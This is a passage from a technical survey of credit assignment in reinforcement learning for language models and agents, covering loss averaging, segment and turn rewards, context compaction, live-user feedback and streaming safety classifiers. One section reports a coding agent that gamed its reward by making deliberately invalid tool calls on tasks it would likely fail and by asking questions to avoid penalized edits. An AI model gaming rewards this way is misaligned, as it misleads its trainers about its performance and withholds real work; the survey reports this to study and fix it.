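A training batch contains answers of different lengths, and the code has to combine all their tokens into one loss. Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. Basic GRPO averages the token losses within each answer first, so each token has a weight of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. Averaging over all 1,100 tokens at once gives every token the same weight.

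| Averaging rule | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Long answer's share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Within each answer | 0.01 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Over all tokens | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 91% |

Answer length affects the update under both rules. The first penalizes long wrong answers less per token and reinforces short correct answers more per token. Under the second, the long answer determines most of the update.

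*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the first rule, averaging within answers, may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. The growth could also be a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. The paper's corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by answer length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives some questions more weight than others. Dr. GRPO used fewer tokens and maintained reasoning performance.

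Other experiments give partial support. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training on right answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO grew from 281 tokens early in training to 295 later, while its right answers stayed at 212. That test used only 100 grade-school math questions, so the 5% growth is weak evidence.

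Dividing by length can also make answers shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this effect is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance. It is stronger in GSPO, a variant that limits the update for whole answers instead of single tokens, because right answers then dominate the updates.

Averaging within answers can also assign credit to text that made no difference. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that unequal weights bias training on openings that several answers share. Suppose a right answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000 begin with the same sentence. Their advantages of +1 and −1 should cancel on that sentence, but each token has a weight of 0.01 in the right answer and 0.001 in the wrong one, which leaves a net push of +0.009 per token toward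 the shared sentence.

*DAPO* (2025) averages over all tokens instead, so that gibberish and repetition get the same penalty per token in a long answer as in a short one. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this made training more stable and answers grow more steadily in length. But it raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, only from 41% to 42%. An earlier change, leaving out answers that hit the length limit, raised the score from 30% to 36%. Penalizing those answers can discourage sound reasoning that only ran out of space. The researchers added their changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

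Averaging over all tokens doesn't stop answers from growing either. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, attributes continuous growth to this rule because it gives longer answers more total credit. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely increased the reward. That comparison didn't vary the averaging rule, so it doesn't confirm the cause. Long wrong answers also carry more weight under this rule, so it should favor length only if long answers tend to be right. Some of the growth came from a loose format rule, which let the model keep adding junk after its final closing tag. Requiring the reply to end there prevented this.

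The same problem arises with the actions inside an agent's run. Suppose a six-token command and a three-token command each receive a credit of +1. If the code averages over all tokens, the longer command contributes twice as much to the loss. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens within each action and then over actions, so both commands contribute equally.

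They tested this with two training methods on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online store) and ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks). Averaging by action raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 2 percentage points on ALFWorld and WebShop. The gains on ScienceWorld appear larger, but the paper's figures for that benchmark conflict.

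### Rewards for short segments

A token such as "neo" means little until later tokens complete the word, so a model that scores single tokens has to judge fragments. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score short phrases instead. Their method starts a new segment wherever the language model is unsure what comes next, because the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its first token. It measures this uncertainty by entropy:

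entropy = −Σ p(token) · log p(token)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The main experiments use a cutoff of 1.75. With natural logarithms, this is slightly less than the entropy of six equally likely tokens.

The preference labels cover only whole replies, so the reward model scores each segment and averages the scores over the reply. Training fits these averages to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model. PPO then trains the language model on the segment rewards, splitting each one evenly among the segment's tokens.

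The table gives results for Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and the AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Average AlpacaEval reply (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 19% | 25% | 1,473 |
| Whole reply | 27% | 31% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 26% | 33% | 2,626 |
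| Segment | 31% | 34% | 2,257 |
| Token | 28% | 27% | 1,940 |
| Segment, scored by a whole-reply reward model | 14% | 11% | 691 |
| Whole reply, scored by a segment reward model | 27% | 31% | 2,079 |

Segment rewards also did best with two other models, one with 8 billion parameters. With those models, token rewards beat whole-reply rewards on both benchmarks, so smaller units are not consistently worse than the whole reply.

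The last two rows show hybrids. In the first, a whole-reply reward model scored segments, which made the language model worse than before training and shortened its replies by more than half. This is possibly because the reward model had learned only from finished replies and gave unfinished text low scores, so each additional segment added another penalty. In the second, the segment reward model gave the whole reply a single score, and the results were about the same as with an ordinary whole-reply model. The segment reward model therefore helped only when each segment received its own score.

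The benefit depended on details other than the unit. Typical rewards differ between the start and end of a reply, so Yin and colleagues adjust each reward for its position. With simpler adjustments or none, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to between 17% and 20%, well below the result for whole replies. Putting the entire reward on a segment's last token, or repeating it on every token, gave 26%. Cutoffs that produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens worked well, while a lower cutoff, which produced shorter segments, gave weaker results. A comparison between units therefore also reflects how well the researchers tuned the training for each one.

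### Where a reasoning step ends

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. People can supply its labels, or software can generate them by continuing the solution several times from the end of a step and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the software's labels were often worse than people's. Both methods require someone to define where a step ends.

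Suppose a sign error in one sentence lowers the chance of a right answer from 80% to 30%, and a correction in the next sentence restores it to 80%. If each sentence is a step, the error is blamed and the correction credited. If one step contains both, the chance is the same before and after it, so the step's label doesn't penalize the error. Very short steps can be hard to label, because half an equation may not show whether the model is making a mistake.

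Yin and colleagues' comparison of sentences and segments offers indirect evidence that where text is split may matter as well as how often. Their "sentences" ended at commas, colons and line breaks as well as periods, so many were really clauses. Rewarding these sentences gave lower win rates than rewarding segments, and replies became longer. But the experiment used general instructions and preferences between whole replies, without labels for individual steps. Segments that suit a chat reply could cut an equation in two, and Yin and colleagues left mathematics for later work.

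### Turns and repeated states

The turn is a natural unit for an agent because the environment responds only after the agent finishes a command. A turn-level method gives every token in a turn the same advantage. As with a robot's time steps, the same discount factor spans much more text when applied per turn than per token.

Turn-level advantages normally require a value network. GiGPO, a method from 2025, avoids this by comparing turns that began in the same situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the calculation. The algorithm samples several attempts at one task and groups the turns with identical observations. It then compares the discounted return that followed each turn with the group's average:

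A(turn) = (return after the turn − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose three attempts reach the same page of search results, and the only reward is 1 for success. With a discount factor of 0.95, success two turns later gives a return of 0.90, success four turns later gives 0.81, and failure gives 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.57 leaves +0.33, +0.24 and −0.57 for the choices the three attempts made on that page. GiGPO divides these values by their standard deviation and adds the resulting turn advantage to the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt.

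The comparison is fair only if the observation shows everything that matters. For example, two attempts may reach the same page after one has already put the wrong item in the cart. Observations that occur only once have no group, and they would be common in open-ended conversation.

In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) quote GiGPO's original results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its success rate was higher with GiGPO than with GRPO on both ALFWorld (86% against 73%) and WebShop (67% against 57%). In their own tests on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, GiGPO solved more puzzles than GRPO when rewards were sparse (64% against 29%) but fewer when rewards were more frequent (48% against 61%).

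Whole-attempt credit and turn credit seem to complement each other. On ALFWorld, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* reports success rates of 86% with whole-attempt credit alone, 85% with turn credit alone and 93% with an equal mixture. A method that gave more weight to turn credit when the model's response was unusually improbable reached 97%. Shuffling those weights among the turns of each attempt reduced success to 89%, so it mattered which turns got more weight. These figures come from one training run per method. At least for the adaptive method, the researchers also chose the best checkpoint using the evaluation tasks, which probably inflates its score.

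### One progress signal at several granularities

GiGPO's original signal depends on whether attempts eventually succeed, so it gives the model nothing to learn from when they all fail. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures partial progress with the tests that decide success. It reruns them after every turn and rewards the change in the share that pass.

In their example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two others, labeled Gym and Work. Attempt A reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Attempt B reads the list, changes the time and turns off Gym, but then stops without turning off Work. Both attempts fail, so an outcome reward can't tell them apart. ProCredit gives half a point for full progress, or 0.17 for each of the three tests. Each turn's return is the final outcome reward plus the progress rewards from that turn onward:

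| Turn in attempt B | Progress reward | Return from this turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reads the list | 0 | 0.33 |
| Changes the time | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Turns off Gym | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Declares completion | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm subtracts the average return over all turns in the group, then adds an advantage for the attempt as a whole. Declaring completion too early gets the least credit. Reading the list makes no progress itself, but it gets as much credit as changing the time because all the progress comes after it.

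Ma, Zhu and colleagues then assigned the same progress signal at different granularities. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, with three runs per method, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The milestone version uses GiGPO's grouping and treats turns as sharing a state if the same tests have passed. The table shows the share of test tasks completed.

| Credit unit | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
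|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole attempt, outcome only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Whole attempt, with final progress | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Milestone | 64.7% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Token | 63.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

Adding final progress to the score of the whole attempt didn't consistently help, so most of the gain came from crediting the turn that made the progress. Turn credit beat token credit by 8.3 percentage points in the smallest model and matched it in the largest. Its 3.6-point lead in the middle model is within the variation between runs.

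The token version had no extra information about individual tokens. It spread the turn's reward across them, with credit falling steadily from the first token to the last. Its poor results are evidence against dividing a turn's reward this way, but they don't rule out useful feedback on single tokens.

Discounting had a larger effect than the credit unit in the two bigger models. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, models trained with turn credit completed only 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% of tasks in the three sizes. At that discount, the first turn of a successful ten-turn attempt gets 63% of the outcome reward, compared with 38% in a twenty-turn attempt. The 4B and 9B models learned to take fewer turns, and their performance fell most on medium and hard tasks, which require more steps.

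ProCredit needs a task with several tests that can pass at different times. If the task has only one or two tests, or all of them pass on the last turn, ProCredit has little or no basis for distinguishing turns. Among groups where every attempt failed, 55% still showed differences in progress for the 4B model and 39% for the 9B model.

### Combining turn and token credit

Turn credit leaves open which tokens within a response deserve it. Chen and colleagues' VETTA trains a value network with two outputs, one for the value before each turn and one for the value before each token, and combines the resulting advantages:

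A(token) = A(turn) + α · (token advantage − average token advantage in the turn)

Here α controls the strength of the token adjustment. If a turn has an advantage of +0.6 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, then with α = 1 the tokens get 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average remains 0.6, so the adjustment redistributes the turn's credit among its tokens without changing the total.

On WebShop, this combination reached 73% success with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 55% when the researchers instead added the two advantages. Whether token or turn credit did better alone depended on how they trained the value network. When they trained both of its outputs, token credit reached 67% and turn credit 60%. When they trained only the output in use, token credit reached 45% and turn credit 68%. Each figure comes from one trained model, so some of the difference could be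 chance.

Ma, Sun and colleagues also determine an action's credit before dividing it among tokens. To find the action's credit, they restore saved states from the middle of a run, sample several continuations, and use these to train a value network. To divide the credit, they give a copy of the model the environment's response to the action and check which of the action's tokens become more probable. If the action was helpful, those tokens get more of the credit.

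Removing the separate credit for each action reduced success by 2.1 percentage points on ALFWorld, 1.9 on WebShop and 3.5 on ScienceWorld. Removing the division of credit among tokens reduced it by 1.6 points on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld, but made almost no difference on ALFWorld. The full method required 3.5 times as much interaction with the environment as the method it built on.

A larger log of past runs may not be enough to determine an action's effect, because a condition missing from the log can influence both the action and the outcome, as with the assistant that speaks louder on noisy lines. Zhang shows that it may be impossible to tell from such a log even whether the action helps or hurts on average. Restoring the full state and trying both options would settle this. Giving the model the same text again might not, because that does not restore a web page or file that has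 since changed.

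## Agents that run past their context window and learn in use

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent on a long task may fill the window before it finishes. Many agents then use compaction, in which the model writes a summary, the software removes most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. This creates a boundary wherever the window fills, perhaps halfway through testing a fix. The goal, the files and the web pages stay the same, and only the agent's record of its work changes. Treating the boundary as the end of an episode would cut off all credit for the earlier work.

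### One run with two compactions

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. It finds the faulty file and learns, after several failed tests, that the tests pass only if the computer's clock is set to UTC. When its context window fills up, it writes a first summary that names the file but leaves out the time zone. The software rebuilds the context from the task instructions, the summary and the last two turns, and the agent edits the right file until it has to write a second summary. It then runs the tests, which fail because the clock isn't set to UTC. The agent changes code that was already correct, submits a broken program and gets a reward of 0.

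A single reward of 0 at the end of the run doesn't show whether the first summary, the second summary or the final repair caused the failure. The first summary's credit should depend on how much it changed the chance of success, compared with other summaries the model could have written at that point. Measuring this directly would mean restoring the files, trying several summaries and finishing the run many times from each.

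In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how much summaries matter on average by changing only the model that wrote an agent's summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the agent solved 55.5% of tasks with the best summarizer, 50.5% with its own summaries and 49% with the worst summarizer. The agent needed only about one summary per task.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, found that omissions from summaries caused roughly 90% of compaction failures in coding and web browsing. In one case, an agent was checking three names, and the summary listed only two of them as still to be verified, omitting the correct one. A summary can also keep a fact but propose a next step that conflicts with it. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a summary that recorded an unresolved syntax error but proposed finishing anyway, and the program failed with a syntax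 error.

### Giving every summary the final result

The simplest rule gives every part of a run the same reward. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model this way, with the final reward applied to every token the model writes, including its summaries. Runs whose summaries lose important facts should fail more often, so such summaries should become less probable. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors than a separate, prompted compaction step.

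CompactionRL also rewards only the final result, but it uses PPO with a value network to estimate advantages. The training code splits each run into stretches of work and summaries, and processes these segments separately. If it simply placed the final reward at the end of each segment, the reward would seem to arrive right after the first summary, however much work came later. CompactionRL therefore applies a correction:

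corrected advantage = (γλ)^N · advantage within the segment

Here N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and γλ is the same fading factor as in eligibility traces. Suppose the model in the example wrote 10,000 tokens after the first summary and 3,000 after the second. If γλ is 0.9999 and both summaries have an uncorrected advantage of −1, the first gets −0.37 and the second −0.74. The second summary gets twice the penalty, although the time zone was already missing from the context before the model wrote that summary.

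The correction gives the final reward the right weight for its distance, but Li and colleagues call it an approximation. An exact calculation would pass prediction errors from each segment back to the one before, so the code could no longer process segments in parallel. The correction also weakens credit for immediate effects. If the agent deletes a needed file early and the value network's prediction drops at once, the correction shrinks the blame for that deletion more as the model writes more in later segments.

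The table shows success rates for GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. All versions used compaction during testing.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
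| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| CompactionRL without credit for summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL without the correction for later tokens | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL without averaging the loss over all tokens | 60.0% | 21.3% |

The correction added three to four percentage points, and the averaging rule had a larger effect. If the code averages within segments first, a run with more compactions counts for more in the update. Crediting the summaries added 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, though the SWE-bench gain was about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. With a 30-billion-parameter model, crediting the summaries added 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

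Li and colleagues also had a language model rate summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.52 for the model trained with CompactionRL and 3.30 for the model trained with reinforcement learning without compaction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42 for the difference. The share of ratings between 0 and 2 fell from 22% to 12%. The judge's input also included the work that followed each summary, so a failed run may have influenced the rating, although the judge was instructed to separate the two. Because the second model never trained with compaction, the comparison shows the effect of the whole method.

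### A separate signal for each summary

The final reward is a weak signal for a summary written long before the end, and in GRPO it provides no signal when every attempt at a task fails. Two methods add another signal, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SuffiCE*, have the model write its summary slightly early. The agent then takes three more turns with the full history still in view. Afterward, the training code calculates how probable those same actions would have been with the summary instead:

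summary reward = average log-probability given the summary − average log-probability given the full history

Suppose the agent's next action is to open a particular file, which has a probability of 80% given the full history. If the summary omits the file's name and the probability drops to 10%, the reward is log(0.1 / 0.8) = −2.1. If the summary includes the name and the probability is 70%, the reward is −0.13. Copying the entire history would give a perfect score of zero, so SuffiCE also penalizes summaries longer than 512 tokens.

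*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) applies the summary immediately. At each token the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the run, it measures how far the model's probabilities given the summary differ from its probabilities given the full history. The larger the total difference, the lower the summary's reward. RECAP also trains the later actions by making tokens more probable if the model would have favored them with the full history. This requires processing the old context and the new work together, which can take nearly twice the agent's working limit.

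The next table compares each method with a version of GRPO that also used compaction but rewarded only the final result. BrowseComp-Plus tests whether an agent can answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The WebShop and ScienceWorld figures are average task scores, and the others are shares of tasks completed.

| Method and model | Test | Final result only | With a summary signal |
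|---|---|---:|---:|
| RECAP, Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| RECAP, Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| SuffiCE, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 81.0% | 87.6% |
| SuffiCE, Qwen3-4B | WebShop | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| SuffiCE, Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| SuffiCE, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| SuffiCE, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| SuffiCE, Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 81.5% | 85.1% |

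Jiang and colleagues saw RECAP's large improvement on SWE-bench Verified only when they combined the summary reward with training on the later actions. Adding only the summary reward to GRPO lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 56.7% and raised it on SWE-bench Verified to 47.9%. Training only the later actions gave 60.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and 47.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

The summary reward made a clearer difference in SuffiCE. Without it, the larger model's score on ScienceWorld fell from 85.1% to 80.7%. GRPO's own summaries scored 81.5%, hardly better than the 81.2% from a simple rule that kept only the last turn. Xue and colleagues also checked which three-word sequences from the deleted history reappeared in the agent's later actions. SuffiCE's summaries had kept 77% of them, compared with 29% for the untrained model and 9% for GRPO. GRPO's summaries became shorter during training,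 whereas CompactionRL's became longer and more detailed. The models and tasks differed too much between the two studies to tell why.

### How long one compaction matters

CompactionRL assumes that a summary can affect the rest of the run, and that its share of the credit should shrink as more tokens follow it. RECAP's extra signal covers effects up to the next compaction. SuffiCE's extra signal covers three turns, and its proof that three turns are enough assumes that the agent would then act the same with either context.

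In the example of the missing time zone, neither extra signal would catch the mistake, because the agent edits the right file for the next three turns and doesn't run the tests until after the second compaction. Only the final reward would count against the first summary. But both methods compare a summary with the context it replaced, so they wouldn't penalize the second summary for omitting a fact that was already missing from that context.

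Such late effects seem to be uncommon in current benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how soon a faulty summary visibly changed an agent's behavior. In web browsing, this happened at the first step in 97% of cases and by the second in all cases. On SWE-bench Verified, it happened at the first step in 60%, by the third in 88% and by the sixth in 96%. SuffiCE's own tests on ScienceWorld fit this pattern. It scored 80.6% with a one-turn window, which was below GRPO's score, and 85.1% with three turns. The score fell to 84.2% with five turns, possibly because a longer window takes up context that the agent needs.

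Both methods also assume that the agent behaves well when it has its full history. If a summary leaves out a mistaken diagnosis and the agent stops pursuing it, the change counts against the summary even though it helps. The final reward can offset this, but only if leaving out the diagnosis makes the agent succeed more often.

A summary can also help assign credit to the work before it. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) has the model cite the earlier turns with important evidence. In successful runs, cited turns get extra credit unless failed attempts at the same question cited a similar turn. Turns cited repeatedly, but only in failed attempts, get a larger penalty. Without this comparison, the model could earn extra credit by citing every turn. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a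 32-billion-parameter one. *TRACER* (2026) trains only the part of an agent that decides which tool outputs to delete, and treats extra tool calls afterward as a sign that it deleted something useful.

### When nobody marks the end of a task

In these experiments, a test or a known answer shows whether each run succeeded. An assistant in everyday use rarely has either, and users seldom say when a task is over. To train on live use, a designer has to choose which events count as feedback and how long to wait for them, and the end of that wait then serves as the end of the episode.

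The user's next message is one possible signal, since it may contain thanks, a correction or the same request reworded. Another is whether the user keeps, changes or undoes the assistant's edits to a file. Silence from a user is as ambiguous as silence from TAMER's trainers. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code completion tool that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who needs 12 seconds to read a long suggestion therefore counts as rejecting it, which could teach the model to keep its suggestions short.

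How long a system waits before judging an action can change the result. Suppose an assistant changes a billing script at 10:00, the user replies "thanks, looks good" at 10:05, and at 16:00 undoes the change because the invoices are wrong. The change counts as a success if the episode ends with the next message or after half an hour without activity, but it can count as a failure if the window is 24 hours. A longer window also includes more unrelated events, such as the user undoing a correct change because the company has new prices.

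*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest of these windows. Each request to the model carries a session identifier that groups related messages. When a new message or tool result arrives, a judge model uses it to score the previous turn as +1, 0 or −1. Each live prompt gets only one reply, so there is no group to compare it with, and the score itself serves as the advantage. If the user's message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a hint. The system then checks which words in the reply the hint would have made more or less probable, and assigns credit to individual words accordingly. The last reply in a session has no next message, so this method cannot score it.

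Wang and colleagues tested the system with language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. A 4-billion-parameter model that learned from all three together needed an average of 10.3 sessions per user before its first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. When it learned from scores without hints, it needed 14.1. When it learned from each user separately, it needed 15.0, about the same as two tools that store preferences in memory and leave the model unchanged. These preferences are all about the reply itself, so the next message is enough to judge whether they were met. The experiment doesn't test consequences that appear later.

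### Gains and loopholes in a deployed product

Cursor has trained its code completion model on live feedback from users at a large scale. According to ZenML's summary of a case study, this reduced the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

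Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. This can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error. The short cycle also favors a short wait for feedback, because after 24 hours the feedback would apply to a model about five versions old.

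The agent also found two loopholes. The first arose because the training code originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The agent learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. This resembles the simulated robot that learned to fall because nothing counted after the episode ended. Cursor fixed the loophole by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

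In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made. The agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Both loopholes arose from what the scored unit left out, although Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk of the reward function and don't attribute either loophole to the length of the feedback window. A reward for the finished task, including the user's answer to the question and the edit that followed, would reduce the agent's incentive to postpone the edit.

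### Agents that run for days

Coding agents can already work for many hours. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) reports 78 development runs that averaged more than 4.3 hours, with the longest over 12. Those runs compared ways of guiding an agent and did not test credit assignment. The training experiments with compaction were far more limited. CompactionRL and RECAP allowed up to three compactions per run. SuffiCE allowed up to five, but its trained agents averaged one or fewer on every benchmark.

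An agent that runs for days might compact its history dozens of times, and small losses could add up. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a fact, the fact survives three compactions 94% of the time but 50 compactions only 36% of the time. A signal for each summary therefore seems more valuable in longer runs. SuffiCE's results on ScienceWorld provide some evidence for this, as its lead over GRPO was 1.8 percentage points in runs without compaction and 8.2 points in runs with at least two compactions. But the two agents compacted on different tasks, so the groups are not strictly comparable.

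Feedback from users will also arrive later. Cursor's agent currently gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to the user every few hours or less often, and argue that feedback on a complete result will be clearer. That is plausible, but feedback on three days of work would also have to cover thousands of actions and every summary the agent wrote along the way. OpenClaw-RL currently excludes requests for organizing memory from its training data. If an agent's compaction requests fall into that category, user feedback would not directly train the agent to write better summaries.

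## Safety judgments on partial and continuing output

Feedback that arrives hours after an action can still improve the next version of an agent, but a check meant to prevent harm has to happen while the harm can still be prevented. A streaming guardrail is a classifier that judges the safety of a model's output while the model is still producing it. It has to use incomplete evidence and usually makes many judgments per response.

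### Checking before release

When a chat service displays words as the model writes them, a verdict on the finished response comes after the user has read it. Frost (2026) points out in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that a check cannot recall text that has already been released. The system therefore has to check each piece before releasing it. The same applies to speech, because a listener hears each word as it plays. With a robot, the detector has to respond early enough for the robot to stop before it causes harm. If an arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and the detector needs 0.2 seconds to respond, the warning signs have to appear at least half a second before contact.

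The meaning of partial text can also change as more text arrives. Frost studied simple rules that search for fixed patterns, and even their results can reverse. A rule that looks for the whole word "cat" matches text that currently ends in "cat", but stops matching if the next letter is an "s". The problem is harder for classifiers that judge meaning, since a sentence that mentions an overdose may turn out to be about preventing one.

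| Check after every | What the classifier sees | When the system can act | What the training labels mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Text that may stop mid-sentence | Almost immediately | The token where the response becomes unsafe |
| Sentence | All complete sentences so far | Before showing the latest sentence | Whether the text so far is unsafe |
| Response | The whole text | After the model has finished | Whether the whole response is unsafe |

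### Labels for unfinished text

People can label a whole response fairly easily, but they often disagree about the exact token at which it becomes harmful. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic way to find that token. For each token in an unsafe response, several language models continue the text from that point, and a classifier judges the completed versions. If it rates at least 85% of them unsafe or borderline, the token becomes a candidate. A second model then judges the text so far without guessing what follows. This keeps harmless opening words from being flagged just because the models tend to continue them harmfully. The first token that fails both tests marks the onset, and every token from there on gets the response's unsafe or borderline label.

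The resulting classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, flags a response after two unsafe tokens in a row. Its average F1 score was about two points lower than that of a version that reads complete responses. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe responses caught, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and the classifier's first alarm fell inside that sentence in 86% of them. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the classifier detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 67% of those cases.

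Checking whole sentences gives the classifier more context. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer until a classifier has approved the text up to that point. Meanwhile, the language model writes the next sentence, so the display stays one sentence behind. In the paper's simulations, an average response had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the added delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finished before the model had written the next chunk.

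Yu and colleagues trained the classifier on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, taking more of the partial ones from around the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, a standard safety benchmark, adding partial conversations raised the share of unsafe responses caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point.

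The buffer is less suitable for speech. Yu and colleagues note that audio has no explicit sentence boundaries. Even if it did, holding back a spoken sentence would delay a full-duplex assistant by a few seconds, while the methods for training its timing differ by fractions of a second.

A third approach avoids marking an onset. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a classifier called StreamGuard to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are:

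target = (harm of continuation 1 + … + harm of continuation M) / M

Four language models each write four continuations of a partial response, and a safety judge scores all 16 completed versions from 0 to 1. If 12 score 1 and four score 0, the target for the partial response is 0.75. This target can rise before the text contains anything harmful, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream labels the text safe until the text itself fails the second test.

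Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the same 813 responses and counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. StreamGuard was on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size. On safe responses that resemble unsafe ones, the two models had nearly equal false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 4.6%.

Forecasting still requires deciding how cautious to be. Training on the most harmful continuation instead of the average raised on-time alarms to 95.1% but raised false alarms to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful one gave 82.5% on-time alarms and 4.1% false alarms. The results also depend on which models write the continuations. With a single Llama-family model, 93.8% of alarms were on time, compared with 85.9% for a single Qwen-family model.

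### Early alarms and conflicting scores

These tests count an early alarm as a success, and most of the harm in them begins early. According to Kavumba and colleagues, the marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of the 813 responses. A classifier that flagged every response at the start would place its first alarm in the right sentence 91% of the time, more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, and would always be on time. SentGuard's measure has a similar weakness because it counts sentences from the start of the response, not from the start of the harm. False-alarm rates on safe responses can reveal that a classifier flags everything, but they don't show whether an early alarm on an unsafe response was justified.

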